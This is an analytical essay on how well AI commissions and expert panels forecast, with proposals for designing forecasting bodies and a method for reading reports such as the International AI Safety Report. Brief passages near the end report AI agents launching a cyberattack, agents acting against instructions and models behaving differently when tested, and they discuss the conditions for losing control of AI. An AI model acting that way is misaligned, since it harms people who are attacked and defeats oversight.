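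The nearest matches come from surveys of AI researchers. In 2016, a few months before the academy committee of 2017 reported, 352 researchers estimated when AI would pass 32 milestones. Their median answers had machines folding laundry by about 2022 and writing school essays by about 2026. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back a year after ChatGPT started writing essays and found that laundry was still too hard. The academy committee had made a similar mistake when it judged the spread of self-driving vehicles likely and human-level reading less likely. (Asterisk nevertheless judged the researchers' overall record "just right".)

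The second comparison is closer. In November 2024 the next academy committee wrote that human expertise would remain essential at the frontier of every field. A month later, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a mathematical problem of the order of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median date was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, the median was about 28 years too late, while the committee's claim is harder to score because people can still disagree about what "essential" means.

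Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, in July 2025. He had chaired the American security commission that did not foresee everyday chatbots in its 2021 report. Four more years of evidence must have helped him, but a chairman speaking alone can also say things that 15 members wouldn't agree to sign.

### Does vagueness matter?

On this evidence, commissions are no worse than other forecasters at predicting the direction of technology. Defenders of commissions can add that exact numbers often express more confidence than is justified. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the solution of September 2026 proves correct, that forecast's Brier score will be a respectable 0.16, although hardly anyone on the panel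 is likely to have expected success within about a year.

Numerical forecasts can also mislead because of how a question is framed. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the LEAP panel after critics objected to the framing of one question, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The question asked people to predict the panel's later judgement, which isn't quite the same as predicting the event.

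Forecasters who make precise predictions find out sooner when they are wrong. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that superforecasters had raised their average by 0.39 levels and experts by 0.20. Most commissions have disbanded by the time anyone could correct them, and vague wording makes it harder for their successors to learn what went wrong. This difficulty in learning from mistakes seems a bigger handicap than any lack of foresight.

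### Diagnosis instead of prediction

The better defence of commissions is that they can explain why something is happening, which ministers need to know and forecasters with good records may have little to say about. The MIT task force, for example, compared the United States with Sweden, Germany and Canada. All four faced similar technology and trade, but American workers did worse, so the task force blamed American institutions, including weak unions and a low minimum wage. Anyone can check that argument against existing data without waiting until 2040.

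The academy committee of 2025 likewise declined to forecast total employment and asked what would happen to the value of expertise. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2021 the controllers earned about $131,000 and the guards $31,500, largely because few people can do the controllers' job. A technology that makes a scarce skill common can therefore cut pay without cutting jobs, and a forecast of the number of jobs would miss this. London has as many traditional taxi drivers as ever, but their earnings fell by about 10% when Uber arrived, because drivers with satellite navigation no longer needed to memorise the streets.

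Advice based on a diagnosis still depends on a forecast, because it works only if the same causes keep operating. For example, stronger unions might not help workers much if AI could replace most of them. But a panel can at least state its assumption that those causes will continue.

Forecasts are also becoming easier to obtain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found AI systems roughly level with superforecasters on its test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cautions that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Ministers ask commissions many conditional questions.

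### Do institutions set the pace?

Commissions would have an advantage over technical forecasters if institutions determine how quickly AI affects people. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. In medicine, for example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials, so the useful question is how to make trials faster. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025.

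The record of AI forecasters gives it some support. Nardo argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that the people who predicted AI's abilities well did much worse on politics, the economy and culture. Todd found that AI was years ahead of forecasts in mathematics but had not yet greatly affected output or employment, as most forecasters had expected.

However, the effects may also be slow because AI still can't do enough of the work. Kapoor and colleagues themselves describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If that gap is delaying the effects, better models could remove the delay without institutional reform.

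The two explanations lead to different predictions. If institutions set the pace, hospitals or countries with the same AI models should get very different results depending on how they organise their work. Evidence against Kapoor and colleagues would be a jump in productivity or a loss of jobs within a year or two of a new AI ability, across many industries, including heavily regulated ones that had hardly reorganised. Revenue growth is already mild evidence against them, since the combined revenue rate at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025. But revenue measures how fast customers are buying AI, not how much they have managed to do with it.

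## How should a commission on advanced AI be designed?

A government that wants useful forecasts about advanced AI should probably set up a small standing commission and ask it how likely specific developments are by specific dates. The government should also let members publish their disagreements and require the commission to score its old forecasts before issuing new ones. Hardly any past commissions worked this way. Nobody has run similar commissions under different rules to compare their results, so most of the evidence comes from individual failures and from forecasters who weren't commissioners.

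### The question and the members

ALPAC looked only at what the US government needed to translate, so it overlooked demand from businesses and other countries. A commission on advanced AI should be free to consider every use of the technology, including uses outside its sponsor's field. The National Research Council gave similar advice to American military sponsors in 2010, noting that the Defense Department had built GPS for military purposes and people were now using it to find lost pets. But a panel with a very broad mandate may not commit itself to anything specific. The sponsor can reduce this risk by attaching a short list of questions that the panel must answer with a date and a probability, such as whether call centres will employ half as many people in 2032 as they do now.

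Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. In 1966 Thomas Watson Jr. stayed out of the automation commission's recommendations on computers because IBM sold them, although he knew more about computers than most of his colleagues. The people who know most about unreleased AI models likewise work for the companies that make them. They could give evidence and answer questions, while members with no stake in those companies make the forecasts. This would make the forecasts easier to trust, but not necessarily more accurate. ALPAC judged the quality of translation systems well, and none of its members were still building them. But the American committee that chose the right network design in 1994 included several people who had built the internet.

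The National Research Council also wanted younger and foreign forecasters, because many official lists of coming technologies came from Western experts over 40. It hoped to use data from a trial platform, Signtific, to test whether younger people would make different forecasts. According to its *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010), the data were not detailed enough for that test, and nobody had recorded which region or culture each contribution came from. The case for including these forecasters is plausible but still lacks evidence, and including them makes recruitment slower and more expensive.

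### A deadline in months

The commission of 1966 had about a year and met two days a month, which was rather little time for a ten-year forecast. The academy committee of 2025 took too long. Twenty months passed between its in-person meeting in March 2023 and the release of its report, and the National Academies acknowledged that AI had "improved tremendously" while the committee was working.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay can matter. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts, cites a study of how long a software task AI systems can complete, measured by the time it takes a person. That length has been doubling every four to seven months. Over m months, with a doubling time of d months, it grows by a factor of

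2^(m/d)

It would grow to between 7 and 32 times its original value in 20 months, but by only 35% to 68% in three months. A panel that reports quickly therefore describes technology much closer to what its readers will face.

Working quickly also has drawbacks. The Royal Society thought haste had harmed Britain's foresight panels, and a new American commission can need six months just to set up. Short deadlines therefore suit a body that already has staff and only needs to update its last forecast.

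### Recorded dissent

A reviewer of the 1966 report complained that the members' determination to agree had kept awkward subjects out of the text. The problem is worse for surprising technologies. The National Research Council argued that methods requiring experts to agree don't suit them, since a technology is often disruptive because few experts expected it to mature when it did.

Suppose ten members of a twelve-person panel give an event a 5% chance and the other two give it 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is about 14%. A consensus report would probably call the event "very unlikely", and the minister would not learn that a sixth of the panel thought it more likely than not. The panel should publish the median along with every member's figure, and the two dissenters should explain theirs.

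The group's combined forecast still belongs at the top of the report. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, combining people's forecasts made them considerably more accurate, so a reader who always trusts the boldest dissenter will usually do worse than one who trusts the group. Publishing dissent also lets politicians quote whichever member suits them, and it may have little effect, as with the replies printed alongside Lighthill's report.

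### Numbers beside the words

Words alone can hide disagreement, as Sherman Kent found with "serious possibility". The best-known remedy is the calibrated language of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Mastrandrea and colleagues set out in 2010. Its authors work through three steps:

1. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high.
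2. From those two ratings they judge their confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high".
3. If they can quantify the uncertainty, they add a phrase with a fixed meaning, such as "very likely" for 90–100%. Unless they state otherwise, this phrase implies high or very high confidence.

Confidence is different from likelihood: a person can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Evidence about advanced AI is often limited and experts disagree, so a commission that copied the climate rules might give hardly any probabilities. It would do better to always give a probability and state how far a year's news could plausibly move it.

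Readers need to see numerical probabilities next to the words that express them, as Wintle and colleagues found with American intelligence reports. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the climate panel's probability phrases in 24 countries. People read the phrases as closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and printing the numbers alongside them reduced the error.

The climate panel's ranges are also too wide to score. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 66% has a Brier score of 0.44 and a forecast of 99% has a score of 0.98. A commission should therefore publish a single probability or a narrow range.

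A commission member who is unsure of a probability can give a range, such as 10% to 40%, and a scorer can grade both ends. This addresses the objection many experts have to giving probabilities, which is that a single figure such as 25% looks more exact than their knowledge. Writing "possible" instead would be no more honest, and it would hide how unsure the member is.

Critics can also use a precise forecast against the commission that made it. In 2007 the climate panel called the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 "very high". In January 2010 it admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated, and opponents used the mistake to attack climate science in general. A vaguer sentence would have avoided much of this damage, but it would also have been harder to correct. A commission can protect itself better by publishing dozens of forecasts and stating in advance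 how many it expects to get wrong. For example, if it gives twenty events a 10% chance each, about two of them should happen.

Some members may still refuse to put their names to numerical forecasts. They could submit their forecasts anonymously, as in a Delphi survey, but then nobody could check which members forecast well.

### Scenarios and signposts

The 1966 employment projections assumed a single future with 3% unemployment, which never came. The 2025 academy committee offered three scenarios, and the National Academies advised the government to plan for extreme ones, such as AI that can do most of the cognitive, emotional or physical tasks people now do at work. But scenarios without probabilities can't be wrong, and a minister can't use them to tell which one is coming true.

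The National Research Council's 2010 design for a "persistent" forecasting system, meaning one that operators update continuously, addresses the second problem. It uses three terms, which the National Research Council explains with examples:

- A **measurement of interest** is a quantity to track, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram.
- A **signpost** is a recognisable future event that people could act on, such as the sale of a battery that beats petrol on weight, volume and price all at once.
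- A **signal** is a piece of news that bears on a possible disruption, such as a large order for touch screens from Apple.

The system's users first state their question. Experts and members of the public then describe several possible futures. Forecasters use a method called backcasting, in which they work backwards from each important future to the events it would require and mark the signposts along the way. Software and staff watch for signals. Experts dismiss each signal or pass it on, and the operators revise the forecasts.

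Suppose one scenario has AI doing most of the work of trainee lawyers by 2032. Working backwards, the forecasters might decide that AI would first have to draft contracts as reliably as a trainee, and that insurers would have to cover its mistakes. They could measure the share of AI-drafted contracts that pass a blind check. A signpost could be three of the ten largest law firms halving their trainee intake. A signal would be one insurer asking its regulator about covering AI's mistakes.

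The system's operators also have to decide how strong a signal must be before they raise an alarm. The National Research Council recommends a low threshold for developments with a high impact, and simple arithmetic supports this. An investigation is worth its cost if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the warning is right, L is the loss that acting early would prevent, and C is the cost of investigating. If an investigation costs £10 million and could prevent a loss of £2 billion, a probability above 0.5% is enough. If it could prevent a loss of only £20 million, the probability has to exceed 50%. Low thresholds will produce many false alarms, which ministers may learn to ignore.

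The system also relies on wide participation. The National Research Council cited research suggesting that experts don't necessarily forecast better than a crowd. It proposed using both because experts can miss solutions from neighbouring fields.

None of this has much of a track record. The Signtific platform came from the Institute for the Future, which had forecast the spread of videotex in 1982. By November 2008 its experts had contributed 697 signals and 262 forecasts, but more than half the signals came from people in the United States, and the National Research Council found that too few people took part in each forecast to give a meaningful average. Its committee eventually judged the platform's output to be of no use for forecasting disruptive technologies.

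An older British system, Delta Scan, produced readable forecasts from more than 250 experts, but it gave a single outlook and updated it slowly. It forecast that radio tags would probably be in wide use by 2015 and would put an end to mislaid objects. The tags did spread through shops and warehouses, but people still mislay things, and the popular devices for finding them mostly use Bluetooth.

The committee's two reports also give different impressions of the cost. The National Research Council warned in the first that the system would need far more investment than traditional forecasting, but thought in the second that a first version would need only modest staff and money. Language models can now do much of the reading and sorting that the committee wanted from software, so the lower estimate is more believable today than in 2010.

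The National Research Council committee wanted forecasters to begin with emotionally powerful stories about the future, partly to move officials to act. This seems risky, because vivid details make a story feel more likely even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true. If a story has five steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only a 33% chance. A commission that publishes such stories should print each one's overall probability beside it.

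### A body that returns to its forecasts

Unlike a commission that disbands after reporting, a standing body can correct itself, and its staff can improve with practice. But it needs money every year and may start to defend its earlier opinions. Frequent revision can also hide missed dates, as with Japan's driving roadmaps, so a standing body should keep every old forecast online in its original wording and score the original as well as the revisions.

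The commission should be required to score the previous report's forecasts, with a separate budget for the work. Japan's government has done this for decades, although some of its reviewers were also working on the next survey. The National Research Council wanted both insiders and unaffiliated outsiders to assess its proposed forecasting system, and the system's operators to find out why they had missed past disruptions. Its list of common reasons for missing them includes not knowing enough to ask the question, scattered information, and assuming that the future will resemble the past. These call for different remedies, since better data won't help a panel that never asked the question.

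The commission should publish each forecast with a rule for judging whether it came true. The main drawback of scoring forecasts is that members who expect to be graded may prefer easy questions, so outsiders should choose some of the questions.

### The UN's panel on AI

The most prominent new body is the UN's scientific panel. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members to three-year terms in February 2026. The members first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The table compares the panel with the American academy committee of 2025.

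| Design choice | UN panel | Academy committee of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | AI and work |
| Members | 40, from every UN region | 10 authors, mostly economists and computer scientists |
| Time | About three months for the first report | Years |
| Agreement | "Broad consensus", with no need to endorse every point | Every member signs off, but may write a dissent |
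| Probabilities | None in the executive summary | "Unlikely" for one scenario, nothing for the other two |
| Several futures | None in the executive summary | Three scenarios |
| Standing body | Yes, with annual reports | No |
| Duty to score earlier forecasts | None in its published account of its mandate | None, though it admitted its predecessor's errors |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is strongest on speed and continuity. Its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* web page. It can also report between annual reports, and announced its first thematic brief in September with *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

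The UN's AI panel looks reasonably independent on paper. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and they had full discretion over their report's content. By contrast, governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, which gives them a stake in the findings but also a chance to soften them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments that fit political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence. Funding could upset that balance, because the AI panel's secretariat depends on contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund.

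Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's attempt at neutrality was itself political. The agreed definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. Forecasts that leave out the people responsible are also harder to score. For example, "AI will displace workers" doesn't name who makes the decision. If the forecast were "employers will replace a tenth of their customer service staff with AI by 2030", a scorer would know whose behaviour to check.

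The panel's forecasts are weaker than its procedures. The executive summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that if the present rate of improvement continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. The panel could have given a date. In May 2026 the best systems had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 3.1 hours. Task length would have to double about 3.7 times (log₂(40 ÷ 3.1)) to reach a 40-hour working week. At four to seven months per doubling, that would happen between about August 2027 and July 2028. If the panel attached a probability to that range, its own members could score the forecast before their terms end in early 2029.

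The panel also says that by the time policymakers have clear evidence about AI, it may be too late to act on it. Signposts would help because governments could agree now on how to respond to a particular event, and would then need only to recognise it when it happened. The panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, but it could publish the signposts and leave the responses to governments.

### National bodies on AI and jobs

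The AEI-Urban commission on AI and the American workforce has no government sponsor that could require it to score its report later, but it could promise to do so.

In 2025 a National Academies committee proposed that the government explore chartering an independent non-profit organisation to combine public statistics with data from private companies. Firms such as LinkedIn and the payroll company ADP can see changes in hiring and pay before they appear in official surveys. The organisation would depend on companies' willingness to share commercially sensitive information, and it would not be a forecasting commission. But a commission on AI and jobs would badly need its figures. Economists already disagree about how many of the missing white-collar jobs of 2026 are due to AI, and without better data they will disagree in the same way about any forecast for 2032.

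## How should a commission's report on advanced AI be read?

Few panels publish dated forecasts with probabilities and named dissenters, so readers have to work out for themselves how far to trust what they get. The past record suggests a method:

1. Find the date on which the panel stopped gathering evidence, and the age of the systems it describes.
2. Mark each statement about the future as a forecast of capability, deployment or impact.
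3. Write down its horizon and probability. If the panel gave neither, leave the space blank.
4. Compare the forecast with a baseline, such as the present trend.
5. Look for a similar forecast that went wrong, and correct for that error.
6. Read what the panel called unlikely, then ask what it left out.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The International AI Safety Report is a good document to try this on. World leaders asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government commissioned it, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, and Britain's AI Security Institute helps run it. The second edition came out in February 2026, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a paper from November 2026, still cites that edition.

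*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of more than 30 writers with full discretion over the text. The chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sent reviewers.

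It is hard to say whose forecasts this report contains. Unlike members of an American academy committee, its advisers don't have to sign off on the text, and a disclaimer warns that it may not represent the views of any individual, even the chair. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects institutions to slow its effects. Where experts disagree, the writers usually describe both positions without reporting how many people hold each.

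Two shorter updates followed the first edition of January 2025, the second of them in November 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in October 2025, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that a single annual report could not keep up. But the 2026 edition does not score earlier forecasts. The writers say only that developments were largely consistent with the rapid progress described in 2025, and elsewhere that AI is improving "faster than many experts anticipated".

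Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). If the two reports agree, that is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between reports led by different people would be.

### Six statements about the future

| Statement | Kind | Horizon | Implied probability | Most similar past error | What to do |
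|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will complete software tasks that take engineers "multiple days" | Capability | 2030 | High if the trend continues | Academy committee of 2017 on reading: too late | Shift the date earlier |
| AI will score 55%, then 75%, on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems | Capability | 2027, then 2030 | 50% each | AI researchers' surveys: too late | Accept as settled |
| Use of self-driving vehicles "will still be limited" | Deployment | 2030 | High, but no number | Driverless car targets: too early, so this may overcorrect | Accept, with a definition |
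| AI research will fit six years of progress into two | Capability | "Next few years" | 20% or 8%, depending on the group | The "less likely" list of 2017 | Widen the range |
| There "may still be plentiful employment opportunities" | Impact | None | None | 1966 commission: right on jobs, weak on pay | Treat as open |
| People could lose control of AI, perhaps leading to human extinction | Impact | None | None | "Serious possibility": words that hid the odds | Treat as open |

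The software forecast rests on a trend. When the evidence closed, AI could complete half-hour tasks 80% of the time, and that length had been doubling about every seven months. By May 2026 it was 3.1 hours. At the old rate, the increase should have taken

7 × log₂(3.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 18 months

but it took about six, or a few more if the half-hour figure was already old. Even if progress now falls back to the slower rate, AI should reach two eight-hour days of work by the autumn of 2027. The forecast applied only "if capabilities continue to improve at their current rate", so a pedantic scorer could call it void because they improved faster. It is more useful to move the date from 2030 to 2027. However, Bengio and colleagues caution that the test tasks are tidier than real software work, and an 80% success rate is too low for many employers.

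The mathematics forecast has already come true. Benjamin Todd reported that models scored 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. Even if all their failures were in the easiest quarter of the problems, they would have solved 76% of that quarter. The forecasts' Brier score of 0.25 does not show how far off the experts were. They gave models an even chance of reaching 75% by 2030, and models reached it at least three years earlier.

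The forecast about vehicles also comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Other panels have been too slow about software and too fast about physical equipment, so the experts' slowness elsewhere doesn't mean they are too slow about cars as well. They also seem to have allowed already for earlier official dates being too early, citing cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulation, so those earlier errors are not a reason to push the date back.

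But "limited" needs a definition, because self-driving vehicles could be rare on the roads and still dominate the taxi trade. If Waymo reached its target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and then doubled its fleet every year, it would have 160,000 cars at the end of 2030, fewer than one in a thousand of America's registered vehicles. If each car did the work of three full-time drivers, the fleet would replace 480,000 people. The White House counted 545,000 taxi and self-employed drivers in 2015.

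The report's use of "may" about jobs gives no probability, and the report describes a real disagreement among economists. Some expect new work to replace the old, while others think wages and employment could fall significantly if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, but other studies found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs reported since then fit either view. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a July 2026 open letter that called for action on possible near-term economic disruption (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), which is evidence of concern but not of job losses.

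Bengio and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Like the White House's figure of two to three million driving jobs, this is a measure of exposure, and it includes jobs in which AI would help the worker. It is not a forecast of unemployment, though people have misquoted exposure figures that way before.

### Why the evidence date matters

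The 2026 edition covers evidence "published before December 2025", so a reader in December 2026 is relying on evidence at least a year old. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows by a factor of 3.3 to 8 in a year, compared with 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months since publication.

The report cited even older test results, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, as evidence that AI could not reliably copy itself to new computers and keep running. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, about 18 months before the cut-off.

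Statements in the present tense go out of date fastest, and readers easily mistake them for forecasts. Bengio and colleagues wrote that fully autonomous cyberattacks "have not been reported". Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #79* how agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. On 23 September, Bengio, who chaired the report, said that uncontrolled agents had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

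The writers also said that AI lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported weaknesses in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure, according to *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and finding a weakness does not mean having a working attack. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that AI is too bad at mathematics to threaten encryption.

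The writers were not necessarily careless, since both statements may have been accurate when they wrote them. But a minister who read the statements in the autumn as a description of the present would still have been wrong.

### The less likely passages

According to the executive summary, it is "plausible" that progress will stall, slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Readers who stop there will not learn how likely dramatic acceleration is. In the chapter on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

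A reader should probably lean towards the higher figure, because superforecasters did worse than experts on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. The estimate rose to 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, which readers can watch for. At the time, AI agents beat people on two-hour research engineering tasks but did worse on eight-hour ones. In October 2026, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) listed "AI is building AI" among the year's main themes, although Benaich is an investor with a financial interest in the field.

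Two of the three developments that the 2017 committee called less likely have now arrived. Even if a panel correctly gives each of ten independent developments a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Someone who plans only for the headline findings will more often than not be caught out by something from further down the list.

Loss of control is harder to handle because the forecast has no number. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, AI would need the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and access to systems where it could do harm. They say today's systems lack the abilities. The attack in July seems to fall well short of the definition, but when agents act against instructions, that is evidence about the second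 condition. Treating the forecast as open means checking all three conditions as news comes in, rather than assuming the probability is zero.

The report's four scenarios, taken from the OECD, also omit a sudden advance in general-purpose robots. Even in the fastest scenario, robots still largely lag behind people at physical tasks unless engineers have built them for a particular job. The record suggests that slow progress is more likely, but a government should not treat these scenarios as covering every possibility.

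### When earlier fears failed

A reader who knows that automation has repeatedly failed to cause mass unemployment may be tempted to dismiss every new warning. A simple formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the record can support. If something has never happened in n periods, and one starts with no idea how likely it is, the estimated chance for the next period is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

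There has been no mass technological unemployment in two centuries, or 20 decades, so Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of it in the next decade at 1 ÷ (20 + 2), or about 5%. This is reassuring but far from zero, and the rule assumes that the next decade will be like the previous ones, which is the point people disagree about.

Some official warnings also came true. The American security commission of 2021 warned that AI could write disinformation, and Bengio and colleagues report that people have since used AI in real influence operations. Other warnings may look false because people acted on them. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If no biological attack happens, critics may call the warning a false alarm, though the safeguards could have prevented one.

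A failed forecast about jobs is hardly evidence about biological weapons or loss of control. The panels in the historical record made almost no forecasts of catastrophe, so there is no success rate to apply to new ones.

### Does the past record cover advanced AI?

The best reason to think the record of past commissions doesn't apply to AI is AI's breadth. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people with others, but a system that could do nearly everything might also do the new jobs. AI may also speed up research on AI, whereas industrial robots did little to design their successors. AI models also increasingly detect when somebody is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result, which industrial robots couldn't do.

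On the other side, the Triple Revolution group also thought in 1964 that computers had made past experience obsolete. The record partly reflects how panels work, and today's panels still use vague words, wait for agreement and extend the trend they know best. AI also has to pass through existing institutions. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI that matches doctors in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Exempting AI from the record would also let both enthusiasts and alarmists make claims that nobody could check.

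There is a strong case for using the record to judge forecasts of deployment, because equipment, law and habit still cause delays. The case is weaker for forecasts of what software will be able to do, because the recent errors come largely from one breakthrough. The record offers very little guidance on the effects of AI that could do nearly all human work, since no panel's forecast of anything comparable has ever been checked. If AI begins to outperform researchers on month-long projects, even the record on deployment will become a less reliable guide, because AI could help remove some of the obstacles that caused the delays.
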